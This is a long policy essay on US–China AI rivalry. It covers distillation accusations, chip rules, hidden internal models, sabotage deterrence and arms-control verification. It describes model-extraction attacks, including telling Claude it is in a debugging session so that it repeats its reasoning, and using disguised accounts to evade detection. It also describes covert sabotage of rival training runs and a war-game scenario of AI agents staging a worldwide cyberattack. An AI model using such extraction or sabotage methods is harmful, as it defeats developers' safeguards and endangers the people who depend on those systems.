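In the same month, OpenAI wrote to members of the House select committee on China. It reported signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distill its models and those of other American laboratories, partly through new ways of hiding the activity (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

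Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, also argued that people had wrongly taken rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls didn't work. In its view, that progress depended in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, and taking them on this scale required advanced chips. This may be true, but Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and benefits from tighter controls on them.

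On April 23, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made the accusation on the government's behalf. He wrote in a memorandum that the United States had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China, but he named no companies. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, he accepted that legitimate distillation is a valid part of the industry. He promised to share intelligence with American developers and explore action against those responsible. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

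The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the day before. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favors sanctions, explains how the bill would work. The executive branch would have 180 days to identify who had extracted capabilities from American models, and would publish a list of attackers. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts access to American technology. The president could also freeze a company's property but wouldn't have to, so he could offer not to do so in return for better conduct.

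The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

The US government could blacklist Chinese developers without a new law. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. One of the companies, CXMT, makes memory chips, so distillation cannot have been the reason for every entry.

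### The accusation over Kimi K3

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, and its coding ability attracted attention in Washington. Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop it. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, he also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale and switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He said the company had also acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such systems in Thailand, probably to train its models.

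The allegations about copying and about chips need different evidence. A shipping record might show that Moonshot had the servers, but it wouldn't show that the company had trained on Claude's answers.

On July 23, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and Entity List designations if their covert distillation should "cross the line into IP theft". Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, or internal design. A company can improve a model's architecture and also train it on a rival model's answers, so these changes don't rule out distillation.

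The following Monday, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism". It said the allegations had no factual or legal basis, and it threatened countermeasures.

Officials were more conciliatory in private. At the July meetings in Chengdu, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official quoted by Reuters. The two governments therefore agreed in principle that theft was wrong, but did not agree on when distillation counted as theft.

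### Three agencies accuse six companies

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies' central claim, quoted by CyberScoop, is that distillation campaigns form "the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy and are not just a supplement to it.

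The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the accusations by company. The agencies said that DeepSeek had run campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024. They accused Alibaba of distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models, and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They also said that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained through malicious distillation.

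The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", wording that does not accuse Beijing of ordering them. The government documents Reuters reviewed are consistent with that wording. In January, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package that supports distillation for industrial uses, but the documents do not tell companies to distill American models.

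An advisory from three agencies has more authority than a claim from one company, but it may not rest on independent evidence. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities. The advisory also describes a technique Anthropic had reported, prompting a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. Readers cannot tell how much of the advisory came from American intelligence and how much from the companies' records.

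China's commerce ministry responded the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry called the charges groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry accused the United States of a double standard and promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory.

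Anthropic's own count had also risen. In September, according to The Business Times, the company said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. That is about twelve times the February total. Chinese developers may have copied more, but Anthropic may also have become better at detecting copying or counted more companies over a longer period.

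### Who can check the accusations

To prove that a Chinese model owes its abilities to an American one, an accuser has to establish four things:

| What the accuser has to show | Where the evidence is | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated accounts collected the answers | The American developer's logs | The developer and anyone it shows the logs to |
| A particular company controlled the accounts | Network addresses, payments and account details | The same people, with more difficulty if the traffic was disguised |
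| The company trained a model on the answers | The company's training data | The company |
| The answers explain the model's performance | A comparison with a model trained without them | The company, at great expense |

Anthropic's evidence mostly concerns the first two. The company relied on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It said that metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and that it had used metadata to trace activity to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Its February post describes this evidence but does not reproduce it.

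Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so the match with MiniMax's product plans is better evidence than this switch that MiniMax was collecting training data.

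A false name on an account is weak evidence of distillation. Lawfare describes "transfer stations", services that pass requests to American models while hiding where the requests come from. Chinese professors, students, programmers and hobbyists also use them, because American companies don't serve customers in China. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated requests. To identify distillation, the company looks for patterns such as tens of thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill. Outsiders don't know how often Anthropic mistakes an ordinary user for a distiller.

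A developer can also get Claude's answers without opening an account. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that foreign developers have bought records of conversations from services whose users were legitimate. If a new model writes like Claude, it may have been trained on answers obtained through false accounts, on purchased conversations or on text that Claude's users had posted online. Its output is not enough to tell which, and the developer may have broken a contract with Anthropic only in the first case.

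Accounts differ on how much distillation has contributed to the progress of Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security's article acknowledged in the spring that the debate had relied on disclosures by the targeted laboratories, and that the public record did not show how important distillation was to any particular company.

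The advisory made a much stronger claim but did not settle the question. Chen and Li complain that it provided no evidence, while The Next Web calls its details unusually specific. Both can be right, because readers may be unable to check even a very specific accusation.

### One side's theft is the other's normal method

Reuters describes distillation itself as legal. The clearest prohibitions are in the contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic, which restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models. American trade-secret and computer-fraud law may also apply. Congress could define the offense more precisely, but China would still not have agreed to the new statute.

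The United States can impose penalties without proving theft in court. As Just Security's article notes, the government bases Entity List decisions on undisclosed and often classified evidence. A Chinese company could therefore lose access to American chips and software through a procedure it cannot inspect. The bill's public reports would reveal part of that evidence.

China has a reasonable case. Both Anthropic and the White House accept that distillation can be legitimate, and Musk has admitted that xAI distilled OpenAI's models. China's commerce ministry said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used output from several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own. Tom's Hardware adds that one could accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of training their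 models on pirated books and scraped web articles. Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis that treats the April memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls, with distillation as the stated reason.

xAI's distillation of a closed competitor is a better parallel than the Kimi K2.5 example. Kimi K2.5 is an open model that anyone can download, so a company doesn't need false accounts to collect its answers.

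China's commerce ministry defends distillation as a technique but does not answer the part of Anthropic's complaint about fraudulent accounts and disguised traffic. Chinese developers could reply that they would have no reason to hide if American companies sold to them openly. Anthropic says it withholds Claude from China for national security reasons, but Chinese developers have little reason to accept that justification.

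Each side can therefore sincerely feel wronged. If the United States imposed sanctions, Chinese officials would see their countermeasures as self-defense, while American officials would see them as a defense of theft. Better evidence about who sent which requests would not resolve this disagreement, because the two governments could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether anyone had done wrong.

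### How developers block copying

American developers acted without waiting for their government. By February, Anthropic had built software to detect patterns of distillation and had tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and startups, because distillers often posed as them.

Much of the effort since then has gone into protecting the models' reasoning. In September, Anthropic described an attempt to extract this reasoning by telling Claude that it was in a debugging session and should repeat its earlier reasoning word for word. Anthropic has made its models summarize their reasoning, so that a distiller who gets past the other defenses collects less useful training data. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic also began to restrict users from editing a conversation's history. OpenAI disrupted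 an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

Companies would detect more distillation if they compared records, since a distiller that one company bans can move to another. But competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law. American developers coordinate to some extent through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but in April they were still limiting what they shared because they were unsure what the law permits.

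The September advisory suggested a less open defense, in which developers could subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. A company that trained on these answers might unknowingly build their flaws into its own model. As The Next Web points out, honest customers who came under suspicion would also get worse answers and have no way to find out. The developers' response to hidden copying would itself be hidden, so the people affected could not contest it.

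### The November rule on chips

On November 16, the US Commerce Department released its rule on renting advanced chips abroad, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sites that operate as a single pool count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting its equipment between buildings. Exporters also need a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-owned companies.

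The rule includes an adverse inference much like the one in European trade law. An exporter has to find out how a foreign data center checks its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the US government will presume that the exporter knew about the restricted use.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it wants to prevent foreign actors from using American computing technology to threaten US security. In its press release, the bureau adds that companies should not be able to get around existing chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. Preventing distillation is not among the stated aims. The design is consistent with them because it covers all Chinese companies, whether or not anyone has accused them of copying, but exempts computing used only for recommending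 products or content, which the bureau considers less of a threat.

Officials also had other reasons to act in November. By the spring, the House had voted 369 to 22 for a bill on remote access to chips, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the technology vendor Introl. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites concern about chips being diverted to China and predictions of intense oversight by Congress. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls against China. He resigned briefly in November in a scandal involving a former executive of a Singapore-based company under scrutiny over suspected chip smuggling.

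Distillation may still have contributed. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, and Bessent, who runs the Treasury, had threatened sanctions over distillation in July. Kratsios's accusations against Moonshot had included using servers in Thailand, one of the five countries the rule singles out. Distillation also makes chip controls less effective, because it lets a developer acquire some abilities with less computing power of its own. A government worried about this would have reason to tighten the controls even if it felt no resentment.

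Bessent appealed to both resentment and fear. In July he wrote that open source was not "open season on American IP". In September, according to Chen and Li, he said of AI competition that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this".

The US response fits fear somewhat better than anger. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, yet a month later it restricted the computing power available to all of them. But sanctions would also have hurt Americans, and nearly 200 US startups had asked the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. Officials may have spared the accused companies for that reason, however angry they were.

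### Beijing's warning and the delayed models

On November 17, China's commerce ministry said the rule ran counter to understandings between the two countries' leaders and that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The ministry also asked to settle the matter through talks. President Xi Jinping was about to host Trump at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19, and a truce that had lowered tariffs was due to expire in January. Officials also expected to hold their first dialogue on AI safety.

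The rule still took effect on the second day of the summit. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on December 1 and said it would review operators' requests case by case. China had threatened countermeasures in July, September and November, but a VOA report of December 3 on the pressures facing Chinese developers mentions neither Chinese retaliation nor American sanctions over distillation.

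A Reuters report in The Business Times, based on unnamed sources, describes delays at two of the accused companies. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The stronger safeguards against distillation are a more likely cause of the first delay than reduced access to chips, to which Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* attributes the delay. The safeguards came before the chip rule, which took effect in the month the model was due and gave existing data centers until February to obtain licenses.

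Moonshot depends more on computing power rented abroad. It had been releasing a major model about every six months, but expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all overseas access. One source thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center and looked for capacity in Europe.

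A different source said that safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed Moonshot's work, and that Moonshot had begun to distill models from Google and Meta instead. If so, the safeguards shifted some of the copying to other American companies' models. Moonshot's denial concerned the performance of Kimi K3, so it would not contradict this account.

These accounts suggest distillation mattered to both companies, but they do not show how much. A developer that misses a deadline may also prefer to blame American restrictions rather than its own engineering. Z.AI kept releasing models, and said its new GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), matched models about three or four times its size.

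The effects may change over time. Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese models could fall nine months behind the American frontier, up from three to six months in September. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, said that Zhipu and DeepSeek were working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips, and that 2027 would be critical in showing whether these systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of Brookings also expects the gap to widen at first, but thinks the shift to domestic chips could make the Chinese industry less vulnerable to supply restrictions. If so, the United States would have gained time but lost some of its power to slow Chinese developers later.

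## How governments respond to AI capabilities that are not disclosed

Moonshot and DeepSeek were accused of wrongdoing, but a developer can also get further ahead than its rivals realize without breaking any agreed rule, by keeping its best model to itself. Rivals then have little to resent, so their reactions are better evidence of the effects of fear alone.

### How far internal models run ahead

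Developers use a new model internally for weeks or months before they sell it, while they test it, train it to refuse harmful requests and make it cheaper to run. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still holding back the model that had reached a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics manuscripts by another unreleased model. Mathematicians can check the proofs, but they can't tell from them how often the model failed or what else it can do.

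The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that AI companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, but outsiders cannot check this figure. The institute is a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda and wants companies to disclose more to the government.

A two-month lead can matter when progress is fast. The research nonprofit METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In August 2025, AI Frontiers cited METR's finding that this length was doubling about every seven months. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months. At that rate, a model two months ahead can handle tasks about 40% longer.

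The lead may also help a company get further ahead. Anthropic says its staff produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it. A company whose internal model speeds up research has a reason not to sell that model, because competitors could use it to catch up. An outsider who assumes the gap is always two months could therefore be badly wrong about a company that has stopped releasing its best models.

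### What governments did about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and let only selected organizations use it. Governments knew from the announcement that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, but they could try it only with Anthropic's permission.

The US government asked for earlier access to models of this kind. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, created a voluntary arrangement in which developers let the government test a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The National Security Agency, the Treasury and other agencies were to develop a classified test to determine which models qualify.

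Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not provide Mythos 5, or a less capable version called Fable 5, to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick had reportedly learned that users could get around the models' safeguards, and officials worried that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models. Anthropic shut off both models for all users. The Commerce Department let specific trusted partners use them again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable on June 30. The America First Policy Institute bases this account partly on a reportedly leaked copy of Lutnick's letter.

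The Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand responded in late June by warning that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes the alliance as saying that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The alliance told company boards to make sure their security would hold up in a real attack, and to use AI to strengthen it.

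The domestic alternatives that Axios describes came from companies. Japan's Sakana AI launched Fugu Ultra, advertising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." The product switches between publicly available models, including those of American laboratories, so it would lose much of its value if those laboratories stopped releasing models. Within days of the American controls, the Italian company Domyn announced an open model that will support all 24 official languages of the European Union, but a project of that size must have started long before the controls.

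Unnamed officials told Axios that the rapid rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency of the Five Eyes warning. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that China might privately have very good models and that Americans were arrogant to assume otherwise. He offered no evidence of such models, and his argument is an example of how easily people can draw alarming conclusions from a rival's silence. Axios concluded that each American attempt to protect the country's lead gives others a reason to find a way around it.

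The documented measures suggest that the government acted more out of fear than grievance. Anthropic had broken no rule by building Mythos, and the Commerce Department eased its controls as the company improved its safeguards, which is what one would expect if the government wanted to reduce a danger rather than punish anyone.

But the government was reacting to a capability that Anthropic had disclosed. According to some reports, a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls, because Lutnick's letter named only the two existing models. Anthropic's customers lost access to the disclosed models, while its staff could apparently keep using a better one. In the economists' account, silence attracts suspicion and so gives a party a reason to disclose, but these controls gave Anthropic a reason to disclose less. Axios suggested that American developers may now be wary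 of showing their most capable models.

### What the law makes developers reveal

California comes closest to requiring disclosure about internal models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies most strictly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months. The public cannot get these summaries through a records request. A company must publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to others.

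New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's law and gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents to the state.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 computing operations in training. But the Act mainly regulates models on the European market, and it exempts research and testing done before a model reaches that market. Its introductory text says that the rules for models should generally not cover purely internal use, but that the most powerful models should always be subject to the relevant rules. A company that uses a strong model only internally could therefore argue that the Act does not apply, and the Commission could disagree.

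These laws address the dangers of AI, so a company can obey all of them without telling its competitors, or the government in Beijing, how large its lead is. The EU's law also exempts systems built exclusively for military or national-security purposes, which are probably the ones a rival state would fear most.

The US government may know little about American companies' best models. Executive Order 14409 covers models that a developer plans to release. It also provides for discussions about whether models under development qualify, but leaves unclear whether the government may test them. The America First Policy Institute notes that officials have no insight into Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, because it has never released a model. The institute proposes that the government extend the voluntary tests to internal models, require access to any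 model that beats its developer's previous best, or ask for regular reports, perhaps monthly, on what internal models can do.

This ignorance also affects rivalry between states. The US government could not honestly assure China that no American company has a model far more capable than the public ones.

### The threat to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

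"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state that built superintelligent AI might lose control of it and endanger everybody, or keep control and be able to dominate its rivals. Both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, so the rivals would disable the project before it was finished. A government that expects this has little reason to start. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers in the Cold War. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

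The saboteur can spy on a developer's messages and staff, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that doesn't work, it can escalate to open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, bombing the data center, or threatening targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing is unlikely to be necessary.

To deter a rival's AI project with a threat, a state has to detect the project, judge when it has become intolerable, make the threat believable and be able to carry it out. Hidden progress makes each of these harder.

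Governments can use satellites to find a huge data center and its power lines, but the images don't show whether it is serving chatbot customers or training a much stronger model. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an undisclosed flaw in iPhones or in the messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. If so, foreign intelligence services may know more about some American models than the US government does. But a company that discovers the spying can improve its security, and the rival then has to guess what the company has done since.

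Even governments with good spies would find it hard to judge a rival's AI progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence about this progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no clear threshold for attacking. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials could photograph launch sites and estimate when the missiles would be ready, but learning that a model does 30% of its developer's research would not give them a comparable date. Sarah Kreps, in RAND's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), sees much of the danger in this long, ambiguous period before anyone has built human-level AI, when governments can easily miscalculate.

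**The threat** has to frighten a government that hopes to go undetected. Let q be the probability that the rival finds the project and stops it, G the gain if the project succeeds, and K the loss if the rival stops it. A government that cares only about expected gains will be deterred when:

q × K > (1 − q) × G

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would gain 100 if its secret project succeeded and lose only the 20 it had invested if a rival sabotaged it. The government is deterred only if q, the probability that the rival detects the project in time, acts and succeeds, is above 83%. If each of those three steps has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has, q is just 51%, so the threat of sabotage alone would not be enough. If the rival could also attack other targets and so raise the total loss to 200, q would only have to be above 33%. A rival that is less likely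 to detect the project therefore has to threaten greater harm, which makes its threat less credible.

The same RAND essay questions whether the threat is believable, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably reply that a saboteur needs only to ruin one important training run, which can be done remotely. Such an attack would be easier, but it might only delay the project.

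Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for cyberattacks. But a victim that never suspects sabotage will not be deterred by it. A developer whose training run fails by accident may also blame a rival that did nothing, and its government might retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge so that nobody misreads an attack, an aim that fits open cyberattacks much better than hidden ones.

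The attacker may also choose the wrong target, because a data center that runs consumer services can look like one that is training a dangerous model. As in the earlier calculation, fear of a large enough loss can justify an attack on thin evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this danger and hope that states will use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and so rely less on spying to choose targets.

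Their precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant and became public in 2010. Stuxnet shows that a state can sabotage a guarded program without a war. But it did not deter Iran, which replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues cite no attack on an AI project in their case for deterrence, and neither do Katzke and Futerman, whose criticism of racing appears below. A successful covert attack might never become known, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that none has happened.

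*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy institute IAPS, separates two claims that critics often treat as one. The first is a prediction that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, because China would sabotage the project to avoid losing its power, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The second is a recommendation that both countries advance slowly under the threat of sabotage, because this is the safest path. Hidden progress weakens the prediction more than the recommendation. Supporters of the recommendation can answer that governments should make their projects easier to see, but the prediction is about what governments will do anyway.

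Another RAND paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), examines the sabotage proposal and what it would mean for policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare its forces to counter an enemy that uses advanced AI, rather than stake everything on winning the race or try to slow it. This strategy has an advantage when progress is hidden, because a country can strengthen its defenses without knowing exactly how far ahead its rival is. But defenses built for a rival two months ahead may fail against one that is two years ahead.

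### Whether a secret race is worth winning

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a secret national project to build superintelligence first. A congressional commission had just recommended that the United States set up a program like the Manhattan Project. Supporters of such a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and tries to show that they make racing a mistake.

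If China understands what superintelligence would do, it will see an American project to build it as a threat to its survival. If China can spy on the project, it can steal the results and keep pace, as the Soviet Union did with secrets from the Manhattan Project. Good security protects the American lead by preventing this, but it also makes war more likely because it gives China a reason to attack before the project succeeds.

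The United States might avoid this by hiding how close it is. Katzke and Futerman think that would probably fail, because China could watch the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. Their argument is strongest for a large project that needs new buildings. They acknowledge that secrecy would become easier if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better methods greatly reduced the computing power needed. Internal models that speed up research could also make secrecy easier, because a company might make a large advance in a data center that rivals already know about.

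A dangerous race can still make sense to a frightened government. In one example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it thinks China has a 20% chance of building one, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, it would hold back. An intelligence report that raises the estimate from 5% to 20% is therefore enough to start the American project, even if no Chinese project exists, and China may then respond to the American one.

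Katzke and Futerman nevertheless consider this a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by building whatever the other does. Read in the way that fits their text, their example has these payoffs:

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A state that holds back gets** | 10 | 0 |
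| **A state that builds gets** | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to a state and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The state should therefore hold back whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11%. With payoffs like these, even very poor information about the rival would be enough to make the choice.

The result depends heavily on how much a state would gain from building superintelligence alone. If it would gain 9 instead of 2, p would have to be above 50%. If it would gain more than 10, the state would face a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not help. Katzke and Futerman estimate a low gain because they think the winner might lose control of the system, and because even a controlled system could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. A leader who expects to be one of those people, or who trusts the engineers, may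 estimate a much higher gain. Rivals can't observe that estimate either, and it may matter more than the number of chips.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Root (2026) explored a similar choice with several mathematical games. When the United States and China choose only once, the main result is mutual sabotage. When the game also includes dangers to both sides that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation to stop the technology from spreading becomes possible. These results depend on assumed payoffs and don't show what either government would do, but they are consistent with Katzke and Futerman's view that a lot depends on whether leaders think winning would be safe.

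### What happens in war games

Officials have simulated some of these crises in exercises. In an early series, which Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described in 2024, teams played governments and AI companies competing for researchers, computing power and data to develop advanced AI. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable. Katzke and Futerman cite the game's finding that states that had fallen behind regularly got into direct military conflict. The state in second place was likely to feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected its independence after the winner deployed its system.

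This somewhat supports the view that losers attack out of fear, since the winner need not have cheated. But the findings rest on what was noticed over 43 sessions by the people running the games, who did not compare hidden leads with open ones. Players also know that nobody will die if they order a strike.

RAND has run a larger program. Girven, who works on it, reports that it held 52 two-hour sessions over about a year, using nine crisis scenarios. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player-hours, or roughly 13 players per session. The players act as senior US officials and advise the president on how to respond. Girven says the program aims to prepare people for such crises, not to predict what governments will do.

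*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) examines the scenario closest to a rival's hidden lead. As the fear explanation predicts, participants favored a more aggressive response if they believed that whoever reached human-level AI first would gain a lasting advantage. However, these beliefs were not assigned at random, and people who already favored a hard line toward China may have been quicker to believe that coming second would be disastrous.

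In another scenario, AI agents that no government controlled carried out a worldwide cyberattack. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* reports that participants most needed to establish who was responsible before they could decide on an international response. A government that suspects a rival of hiding a powerful model might blame that rival for an attack nobody ordered.

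RAND's 2026 exercises offer less evidence about hidden leads. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants about the use of AI to create biological threats. Their proposals included better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members who knew that criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with a particular AI model their government had backed.

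Organizers of an exercise usually begin by telling the players what has happened, but a government facing a hidden lead would not know this. Researchers could test the effect of concealment directly by giving two groups the same scenario, in which China leads in AI, and telling one group that China announced the lead and the other that American spies discovered it.

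## When disclosure and verification calm a rivalry and when they do not

A government that fears a rival's hidden lead can ask to inspect the rival's work. An inspection may show that the lead is two months rather than the two years the government had feared, or that the rival is keeping a promise. It may also give an angry government a way to raise its complaint. But inspectors can discover that the rival is weaker than it pretended, and seeing inside a laboratory may teach their government what to copy or where to attack.

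### How much inspectors can safely see

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control is rare because the inspections needed to verify compliance also expose military weaknesses. A visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned missiles also shows the visitors how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman find the common explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because an honest state could let inspectors in.

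An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough that states don't gain by cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the watching state would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

In the model, one state could secretly build a weapon while the other watches. The first state has no reason to cheat in secret if:

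δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- τ is the chance that monitoring detects secret work in a given period.
- λ is the chance that the work produces the weapon in that period, and k is what the work costs.
- S is what the two states save by avoiding a war or an arms race. It is the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance.
- G is how much better off the first state would be with the weapon than if the other state caught and punished it.
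- δ is how much a state values the next period compared with this one.

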